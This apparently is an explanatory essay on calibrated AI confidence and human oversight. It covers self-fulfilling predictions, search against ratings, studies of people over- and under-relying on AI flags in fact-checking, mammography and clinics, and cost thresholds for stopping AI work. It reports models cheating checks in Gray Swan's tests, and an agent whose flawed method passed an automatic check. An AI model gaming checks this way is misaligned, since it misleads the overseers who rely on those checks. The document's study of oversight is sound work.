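In the previous section's example, engineers repair a machine whenever an AI puts the chance of a breakdown above 90%. Suppose the chance is 95% without a repair and 5% with one. Any prediction above 90% leads to a repair, which lowers the chance to 5%, while any other prediction leaves it at 95%, so no number the AI reports can be correct.

The AI might have been perfectly calibrated during a trial in which nobody acted on its reports. Once the engineers begin to rely on it, their repairs will prevent most of the breakdowns it predicts, which will make it look badly calibrated.

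Other predictions make themselves true. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm and a 99% chance if they panic. If an AI announces a 2% chance of failure, they stay calm, and if it announces 99%, they panic, so either announcement is accurate. An AI that announced 99% for every such bank would be perfectly calibrated, but it would cause nearly all the failures it predicted.

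Let g(x) be the probability of an event after the AI announces that its probability is x. The announcement is accurate only if g(x) = x. This equation has no solution in the machine example and two in the bank example, 2% and 99%. Calibration gives no reason to prefer announcing 2% to announcing 99%.

The AI can avoid the problem by giving a separate probability for each response, such as "95% if you leave the machine alone and 5% if you repair it". But people can check only the prediction for the response they chose. If the engineers always repair the machine, they will never learn whether 95% was right. To find out, they would sometimes have to leave a machine unrepaired, which may be too dangerous.

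### Searching for high scores

Suppose an AI has rated 10,000 plans as 99% likely to be safe, and 100 of them are unsafe. A plan picked at random from these has a 1% chance of being unsafe, but people rarely pick plans at random. If a system searches for the cheapest plan with a 99% rating, it will tend to find plans that save money by leaving out a precaution the AI doesn't check for.

If the search is 50 times as likely to pick any given unsafe plan as any given safe one, the 100 unsafe plans count as much as 5,000 safe ones. The chance that the chosen plan is unsafe is therefore 5,000 / (5,000 + 9,900), or about one in three. In general, if the search is k times as likely to pick any given unsafe plan as any given safe one, it multiplies the odds that the chosen plan is unsafe by k.

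| Bias towards unsafe plans | Plans rated 99% safe | Plans rated 99.9% safe | Plans rated 99.9999% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 50 times | 34% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 50% | 0.1% |

The ratings are still perfectly calibrated for the 10,000 plans as a whole, but the user needs a calibration record for plans that this search chose. A more powerful search would make that record outdated, since it may find more of the unsafe plans that the rating misses.

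The study by Khaitan and colleagues may show this effect. They asked the model to list 100 problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model is more likely to list a problem if it underestimates the difficulty, which could partly explain why it solved so few of them. The model also produced two answers that were correct only because the researchers had left a condition out of the question.

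The model's estimates were still useful for choosing between problems. It solved 4 of the 17 (24%) to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with the problems given the highest estimates, even though those estimates were much too high.

Training can also act as a search for high scores. The AI safety startup Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, points out that a model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the task. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated this way 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% of the time. If developers train a model to get good safety ratings, the ratings' record on earlier models may no longer apply.

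### When calibrated confidence misleads the person using it

A calibrated AI can also mislead someone because of how its confidence relates to her own. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) calls users rational if greater confidence, whether their own or the AI's, never makes them less willing to act. It proves that perfectly calibrated AI confidence can prevent such users from making the best decisions.

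The table adapts an example from their proof to 600 documents. It shows how many have an error, broken down by the AI's report and by how suspicious the reviewer was before she saw it.

| Reviewer's suspicion | AI reports 40% | AI reports 50% | AI reports 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 100 | None | None | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Medium | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | None | 100 of 200 (50%) |
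| High | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| All | 120 of 300 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |

("None" means that no documents fall into that combination.)

The AI is calibrated, and errors are more common overall when the reviewer is more suspicious. But when the AI reports a 50% chance of error, a document is much less likely to have an error if her suspicion is high than if it is medium.

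If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should return the documents in the three combinations where 80 of 100 have an error. She would then be right about 480 of the 600. A user who treats greater suspicion as a stronger reason to return a document cannot follow this rule. Her best option is to return those same documents plus the ones that combine high suspicion with a report of 50%, which makes her right about only 420.

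"Rational" has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier sections. A Bayesian who knew the numbers in the table would follow them, however strange the pattern. But most people would never discover such a pattern, so the result is still a problem in practice.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence aligned with the user's if the event never becomes less likely as either the AI's or the user's confidence rises. The maximum alignment error is the largest drop in the event's probability that violates this condition. In the table, it is 60 percentage points (from 80% to 20%). They prove that when this error is small, some rule that treats higher confidence as a stronger reason to act is close to the best possible.

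The AI's confidence is also provably aligned if it is multicalibrated over groups defined by the user's confidence. In the example, the AI would ask how suspicious the reviewer was and then report either 20% or 80%. The reviewer could return every document for which the AI reported 80% and be right about 480 of them.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested whether alignment affects people's decisions by recruiting 703 people to play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black, and said how likely it was to be red. They then saw the AI's probability and could change their guess. They gained a point for a correct final guess, lost one for a wrong guess, and received £0.12 for each point at the end.

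The AI was calibrated by design, because each probability it gave applied to two piles, one with more red cards than indicated and one with fewer by the same number. The researchers varied the alignment by choosing which sample of cards the players saw. In the group with the lowest alignment, they biased the samples towards the AI's probability, so players saw too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI indicated, and too many when it had less. Another group saw the same kind of samples, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities with a multicalibration method, using data from 302 of the recruits.

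| Cards that players saw | Players | Maximum alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI's probability | 102 | 20 points |
| Biased towards it, with the AI's probabilities adjusted | 100 | 12 points |
| Biased away from the AI's probability | 100 | 10 points |
| Unbiased | 99 | 6 points |

Players whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the two groups with the highest alignment than in the group with the lowest. Adjusting the AI improved final guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the first guess had been right, but weak when it had been wrong.

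The 15-point difference probably exaggerates the effect of alignment. In the group with the lowest alignment, misleading samples often pointed to the same wrong colour as the AI, so the AI had fewer chances to correct the player. The comparison with the adjusted AI is fairer because both groups saw the same kind of samples. It suggests that multicalibration helped a little, although the adjustment removed only part of the alignment error.

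### How well calibrated are current language models?

Refuting a claim of 99% takes far fewer cases than supporting one. The table shows how often two models in Sánchez's study were right when they stated at least 90% confidence. In half the trials, the folder also contained irrelevant documents.

| Model | Irrelevant documents | Answers | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
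| Anthropic's Fable 5 | No | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Yes | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol | No | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol | Yes | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

Without the irrelevant documents, 21 of GPT-5.6-sol's 123 answers were marked wrong. If its stated confidence had been accurate, about 2 would have been wrong. Some of the 21 may have been right, because the grader rejected correct answers in unfamiliar formats. More flexible matching would have accepted another 46 answers across six models and both conditions, an average of about four per model in each condition, which is probably too few to explain the gap. Fable 5 was well calibrated without the irrelevant documents, but we cannot tell from 97 answers at 94.5% how reliable it would be at 99%.

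ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation. More reasoning also seems to help. The average squared error of GPT-5's stated probabilities was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models with the best scores, was underconfident rather than overconfident on all four types of question.

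Small models do much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

Instead of asking a model how sure it is, a user can measure its sampled confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. High sampled confidence takes many samples to establish, because a model that gives the same answer 20 times in a row could still give a different one up to 14% of the time. Sampled confidence also measures consistency rather than accuracy. A model that misreads a table the same way every time will have a sampled confidence of 100% in a wrong answer.

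Training affects both measures. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that models trained on human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than the probabilities they gave to their answers, though still too high. Repeated sampling estimates those probabilities. The 2026 paper tried to train Google's small model Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matched its sampled answers. The planned version failed, and the method worked only with changes the researchers made after seeing the results.

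Models may contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence conveys. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, almost unrelated to the signal that controls their stated confidence. Adjusting the second signal to match the first improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. However, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that such internal signals rank a right answer above a wrong one only about 60–80% of the time. That is better than the small models' stated confidence, which ranks answers at close to chance, but much too weak to pick out the answers that are 99% likely to be right.

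### Judgment without an answer key

All these measurements depend on knowing the right answers, and nobody knows them for many of the judgments people would like to delegate to AI, such as which research project is most worth doing.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used expert opinions instead. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after the discussion and rated one proposal at least two points higher. An AI model gets a pair right if it prefers the same proposal as the researcher.

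The experts' confidence was not a reliable guide at first. When a researcher was strongly confident before the discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed with the preference only 59% of the time. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68%. For the 92 pairs in the final test, Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time.

The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, but on only 48% when it used little reasoning. The other models scored between about 41% and 60%. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so anyone who relied on those probabilities would have relied partly on the order.

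With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and every model except Fable 5 scored within the range that guessing could easily produce. A score far below 50% would suggest that a model's values consistently differ from the researchers', but would not by itself show that the model was wrong.

A LessWrong commenter objected that *TASTE* gave neither side a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might raise both scores, but the test would still measure agreement with experts rather than the quality of the research.

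The most direct way to find out which proposals are better is to carry them out. The AI's proposals were modeled on human-written ones for projects lasting about four months. Supporting a claim that an AI picks the better project 99% of the time would take about 300 pairs judged without a mistake. If no project appeared in more than one pair, that would mean 600 projects, or 200 years of work for one researcher, and people might still disagree about which project in each pair had turned out better.

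## What happens when people check AI output with the help of AI error flags?

People have to decide whether to accept an AI's work even when they have no answer key. They can ask a second AI to raise error flags, which are reports that the work contains a mistake. The reviewer in earlier sections could calculate how far to trust such a flag, but real people rarely do. Sometimes they over-rely on an AI, which means following it when it is wrong, and sometimes they under-rely on it, which means not following it when it is right.

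Flags seem to have helped radiologists find more breast cancers. In other settings, people with AI help did no better than the AI alone. AI help seems to work best when people can check what the AI points to, and when they decide only the cases where they are better than the AI.

### Why a person and an AI can do worse than the AI alone

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 documents and gets 900 right, and a reviewer then overrules 100 of them. If she picks these at random, she corrects about 10 mistakes and introduces about 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to about 82%. To keep accuracy at 90%, she would need 50 of the verdicts she overrules to be wrong, which means catching half of the AI's mistakes.

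Experiments fit this arithmetic. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, summarized in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually fell short of the AI when the AI was better. The average loss came mostly from decision-making tasks, and the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect either way.

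OpenAI ran into the same limit in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to point out bugs in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. Critic models that report more of the real problems also tend to report more imaginary ones.

### Letting people decide the doubtful cases

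Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to get around this limit by finding the cases where people are still better. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users, and asked whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer.

Their AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training in fact-checking. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They measured the rater's confidence by the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. This measure, called sampled confidence, was fairly well calibrated.

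The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowd workers without AI help were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among the workers who rated the same sentence was right 80.6% of the time.

The researchers then used the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 0.62, and the workers' majority answer for the other 280 sentences. The table's figures for the 1,638 confident sentences follow from its other two columns.

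| Who decides | AI confidence above 0.62 (1,638 sentences) | AI confidence 0.62 or less (280 sentences) | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 92% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Workers' majority | 82% | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI when confident, workers otherwise | 92% | 71.3% | 89.3% |

The combination got about 30 more sentences right than the AI alone. The workers were worse than the AI overall, but their accuracy fell less on the doubtful sentences than the AI's did. Confidence can help in this way only if it is roughly calibrated and people and the AI tend to find different cases hard.

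The gain is probably slightly exaggerated, because the researchers picked the 0.62 threshold after seeing which values worked best on these same sentences. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone.

### Should people see the AI's verdict?

Help from the AI might make the workers even more accurate on the doubtful sentences, but it might not, since the AI is less accurate than they are on these sentences. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help against no help, with a separate group of about 72 workers for each. The table compares three of the ten groups by the accuracy of individual workers on the 280 doubtful sentences.

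| What workers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on it too much. They gained 15 points when it was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong, even though the instructions and the display repeatedly warned that it could mislead them. Workers who saw a verdict and a confidence figure, but no reasoning, also did worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong. A verdict alone had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

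The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A likely reason is that a quotation can be accurate and relevant even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Search results alone and a simple debate, in which workers read one argument for each verdict, both made little difference. Workers in both groups may have ignored the material.

We can use the table to estimate when it would be worth showing workers the AI's verdict. If the rates stayed the same on other sentences, workers would do better with verdicts than with quotations alone only when the AI was right more than 74% of the time. Above 76%, accepting the AI's verdicts without involving a worker would be better still, so showing workers the verdict would be the best choice only between 74% and 76%. On easier sentences workers would also make fewer mistakes of their own, so these limits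 would move, but the range would stay narrow whenever people follow an AI's wrong verdicts nearly as readily as its right ones.

The researchers made nine comparisons with the unaided group, which weakens the evidence that the quotations made a difference. If the quotations had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 67.3% and 73.3% would appear by chance about 2% of the time in any one comparison, but it would not be very surprising for one of nine to reach that level by chance.

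### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings for each doubtful sentence so that they could combine quotations with majority voting. With quotations, the workers' majority judged 84.5% of the 280 sentences correctly, which raised the accuracy of the whole system from 89.3% to 91.3%. But people from earlier rounds could take part in this one, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

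Results from a later round suggest that practice helped a great deal. Individual workers without any help were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the doubtful ones, their accuracy had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly above that of workers who saw quotations in the earlier comparison. Quotations now made no detectable difference. Workers who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, were right only 70.0% of the time, clearly worse than those without help.

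| Who decides the 280 doubtful sentences in the later round | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| Workers without help | 90.3% |
| Workers with quotations | 90.5% |
| Workers with quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The evidence is therefore stronger for letting people decide the doubtful cases than for any form of help the study tried. This worked in both rounds, but both rounds used the same sentences.

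Paying workers more for accuracy did not fix over-reliance either. The researchers offered some workers a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Without AI help, these workers did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, reaching 67.1% accuracy, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still repeated its mistakes. Earlier research had found that higher stakes reduce over-reliance, so the effect of incentives may depend on whether people can do anything useful with the extra effort.

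### When people cannot find the mistake

The crowd workers could look up most of the claims they were judging. Researchers who study scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, also want to know what happens when the checker lacks the expertise to judge the claims.

In an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest that people may have done better partly because they answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

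Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55% on average. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she copies it only when she doesn't know, she will score 40% + 60% × 70%, or 82%. She beats the model by 12 points without noticing any of its mistakes on the questions she couldn't answer herself, which are the ones where she needs an overseer's skills.

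In the 2022 data, people did best on general-knowledge questions when they never consulted the model, and each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. That fits the strategy, but it would also happen if hard questions led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern did not appear in the experiment's other task, which asked about stories too long to read in the time allowed. People could hardly have known those answers beforehand, so the strategy cannot explain what they gained from the model on that task.

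Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own. In a preliminary one with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could question it freely were right 69% of the time. People who read an argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model.

The main experiment gave people far more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants went through the same steps:

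1. They said how likely each answer was.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct most of the time but not always, and revised their probabilities. Half of them also received questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research into that answer.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

A participant who copied GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%. After about 16 hours of research per person, participants scored 73% with GPT-4's research questions and 74% without them. For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, legal and medical experts and a Lojban expert later judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

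The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. One participant wrote that nothing they had found "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI must be right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs.

Some increase in confidence could be reasonable, because failing to find a mistake is evidence that there isn't one, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find it. Participants also moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they were somewhat sensitive to the truth. But they seem to have greatly overestimated how likely their searches were to find mistakes. Laypeople who read about surgery for 20 minutes will miss most of the mistakes a surgeon would see. Recchia and colleagues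 acknowledge that the results might be different with expert checkers or better methods.

### Alerts for radiologists

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer are experts, and an alert can show them exactly where to look. In Germany, two radiologists normally read each woman's screening images independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall her for more tests.

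Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied about 460,000 women at 12 German sites. For roughly 261,000 of them, at least one radiologist used software with two AI features. The first labelled more than half of the examinations "normal" in advance. The second raised an alert on about 1.5% of examinations, but the radiologist saw it only after judging the images normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

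| What happened to the alerts | Number |
|---|---|
| Radiologist saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 |
| Woman returned for more tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

About 9% of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis. Most of the accepted alerts were false alarms, but about half of all accepted alerts went no further than the discussion among colleagues. Another 337 women had more tests and were not diagnosed with cancer.

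Overall, after statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They recalled slightly fewer women with it, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The "normal" labels may have prevented some unnecessary recalls, offsetting those caused by false alarms.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. The women whose alerts were rejected did not automatically have further tests, so a missed cancer might not be found until years later. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow them for two to three years. Until then, we can only measure how often radiologists were right to accept an alert.

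The comparison has other weaknesses. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software, and some preferred it for examinations that the AI had already labelled normal. The researchers adjusted for this, but random assignment would have been more convincing. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software. More than half of the additional cancers were early growths confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have become dangerous.

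A randomized trial in Sweden with about 80,000 women found a similar increase, from 5.1 to 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women. The increase was just within the range that chance could explain. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. The AI also decided whether one or two radiologists would read the images, so the trial does not isolate the effect of its flags.

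### Alerts that people mostly did not follow

In Penda Health's primary care clinics in Kenya, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks clinicians' notes during patient visits. A green mark means it has found no problem. Yellow means it has a comment the clinician can choose to read, and red opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted the clinician to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The alert led her to examine the baby herself rather than accept a diagnosis.

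Clinicians did not readily act on the alerts at first. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that early versions of the system raised too many red alerts, which can lead clinicians to ignore them. Some alerts, for example, called for more detailed patient histories than the clinics normally recorded. Even after the company adjusted the system, clinicians who saw red alerts initially left the problems unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose alerts were recorded but not shown. Clinicians began to resolve many more of the problems after the company coached them, showed them cases where an alert had improved someone's care, and told them how their response rates compared with their colleagues'.

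Across all 39,849 visits in the study, clinicians with the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Independent physicians identified the errors from the written notes. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial with 103 clinicians and more than 9,000 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the clinicians' responses.

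| Experts' view of the AI's advice | Alerts | Clinician's response | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed it fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed it partly | 573 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Did not follow it | 232 |

(The two halves of the table count the same 1,000 alerts separately, so the rows do not match up.)

The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 42 of these could have involved advice that the experts rated unsafe or inappropriate, so the main problem was probably under-reliance, with clinicians often too reluctant to follow good advice. The crowd workers in the Google DeepMind study had the opposite problem, because they followed bad advice too readily.

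The trial did not establish that the alerts improved patients' outcomes. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the alerts and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the alerts, but chance could explain that difference. One of the researchers told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful effect, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

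### Good notes and good care

The Kenyan experts saw only the notes, and a study in Nigeria suggests that notes can give too favourable an impression. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 health workers at two clinics see patients and write a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

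The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the comments were helpful. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests did not show that the revisions led health workers to detect more illness, although the revisions did remove some unnecessary malaria tests.

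The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move the tests and prescriptions in a health worker's plan away from the physician's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's, even though they had been trained to expect mistakes and adopt only advice they agreed with.

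A low rate of agreement protects patients only if the health workers reject the recommendations that are wrong. Following a third of the recommendations therefore doesn't by itself show healthy caution, since someone who accepts one flag in three at random will follow just as large a share of the wrong flags as of the right ones.

Part of the problem was that the model had access only to what the health worker had written down. When the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, its comments improved only slightly. An AI that checks a document can flag a conclusion that doesn't fit the recorded facts, but it can't detect that an important fact was never recorded.

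### A correct result reached in the wrong way

People who oversee AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, have to judge how an agent got its result as well as the result itself. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing such agents. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check.

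The researchers found this by going back through the agent's steps. A flag based only on the final number would have missed it. The same method might have given a very different answer on another set of flies.

Other mistakes are hard to see even for someone who is watching. One task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. A biologist in the laboratory did a quick check by plotting the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. But some programming languages count from 0 and others from 1, and an agent that mixes them up can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The legs still alternate on the plot, so the check misses the error.

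Reading everything the agent did is impractical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They argue that an overseer needs to know what the agent can and cannot do, see the relevant parts of its work, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a mistake causes harm. They think developers tend to provide a pause button but neglect the information an overseer needs to decide when to press it.

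This fieldwork shows how mistakes can get past a competent overseer, but not how often they do. It also raises the concern that reliable agents may be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people stop expecting mistakes.

### Does it help to decide before seeing the flag?

A common remedy for over-reliance is to have people form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, and the German screening software was designed to work this way. But the freelancers also started by giving their own probabilities, and the Nigerian health workers by writing their own plans, and neither group became good at telling the AI's right advice from its wrong advice.

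The difference may be that a radiologist can use years of training to re-examine the marked area, while a layperson who has guessed the answer to a question about surgery has little reason to prefer that guess to the AI's answer. Committing to the guess first doesn't change this.

Other remedies also have drawbacks. Jain and colleagues report that explanations contrasting the possible answers make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but also less likely to follow right advice. Showing people the AI's confidence as a number does not reliably help either. Expressing the uncertainty in words may work better.

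### What stated confidence is useful for

In the Google DeepMind study, the confidence figures worked well as a rule for choosing who should decide, but not as information for the people deciding.

The AI's confidence was 62% or less on all 280 doubtful sentences, which meant it was not far from guessing, and the display labelled such figures "low". Yet workers who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence were right 84% of the time when it was right, compared with 86% for those who saw only the reasoning and verdict. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its confidence still did much worse than unaided workers. An accurate warning that the AI was unsure hardly made them more careful. They seem to have given the confidence figure too little weight, which is a different problem from the one in the previous section's card game, where calibrated confidence misled people because of how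 it related to their own confidence.

None of the medical systems relied on people to interpret a probability. The German software used confidence to determine when to interrupt a radiologist. In Kenya, a red alert could mean that a problem was likely or that it would be serious, so a clinician could not tell from the colour how likely the AI was to be right.

Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and a threshold can stop working when the cases change. Hospitals in the UK's National Health Service tried out Google's breast screening AI on 9,266 current cases, which differed from the earlier cases used to test it. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the threshold had to change as a result.

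Sending only the doubtful cases to people also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. In the Google DeepMind study, about 125 of the 1,638 confident verdicts were wrong, more than the 80 or so mistakes that unaided workers made on the doubtful sentences. Even if the workers had judged every doubtful sentence correctly, the whole system would have been only 93.5% accurate. To find the confident mistakes, or notice if they became more common, someone would have to keep checking a sample of the confident verdicts.

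## How confident must a flag, or a missing flag, be before an overseer acts on it?

An overseer can calculate the threshold for stopping an AI's work by comparing the harm of stopping sound work with the harm of letting a serious error through. If missing the error would do much more harm, a weak warning is reason enough to stop, but an all-clear has to be extremely reliable before she can let the work go ahead.

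### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the probability that a piece of work has a serious error, C the cost of stopping it needlessly, and L the loss from a missed error. If she stops the work, she pays C only when it was sound, so her expected cost is (1 − p)C. If she lets it through, her expected loss is pL. Stopping is better when pL > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose an AI writes changes to a bank's payment software. Stopping a sound change wastes $1,000 of engineers' time, and a missed error loses $1,000,000. The threshold is 1,000 / 1,001,000, or just under 0.1%. (In the first section, returning a document took a day whether or not it had an error. The threshold is then C / L, which is almost the same when L is much larger than C.)

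If a second AI predicts a 1% chance of an error, she should stop the change, because she should let it through only if she is more than 99.9% sure that it is fine. A 1% chance of an error is ten times the risk she can accept, so a predicted chance of 99% is far higher than she needs to stop the change.

She may know the loss only roughly. If it could be from $100,000 to $10 million, the threshold could be from 1% to 0.01%. A warning that means a 15% chance of an error justifies stopping anywhere in this range. An all-clear that leaves a 0.1% chance of an error is good enough if the loss is $100,000, but if the loss is $10 million, that chance is ten times the threshold.

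The formula also assumes that stopping a faulty change prevents the whole loss. If the engineers found only half of the errors in the changes she stops, the threshold would double to about 0.2%.

### How often is a flag right, and how often is silence wrong?

Many monitoring systems flag some outputs without giving a probability. Suppose 1% of 10,000 changes have a serious error, and the second AI flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest.

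| | Serious error | Sound | All | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 | 0.11% |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

Most flags are false alarms because sound changes are 99 times as common as faulty ones. But a flagged change still has a 15% chance of being faulty, about 150 times the threshold, so she should stop every flagged change.

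Unflagged changes have a 0.106% chance of an error, slightly above the 0.0999% threshold, so strictly speaking she should stop those too.

| What she does | Errors missed | Sound changes stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets everything through | 100 | 0 | $100 million |
| Stops everything | 0 | 9,900 | $9.9 million |
| Stops flagged changes | 10 | 495 | $10.5 million |
| Stops flagged changes, with an AI that catches 91% of errors | 9 | 495 | $9.5 million |

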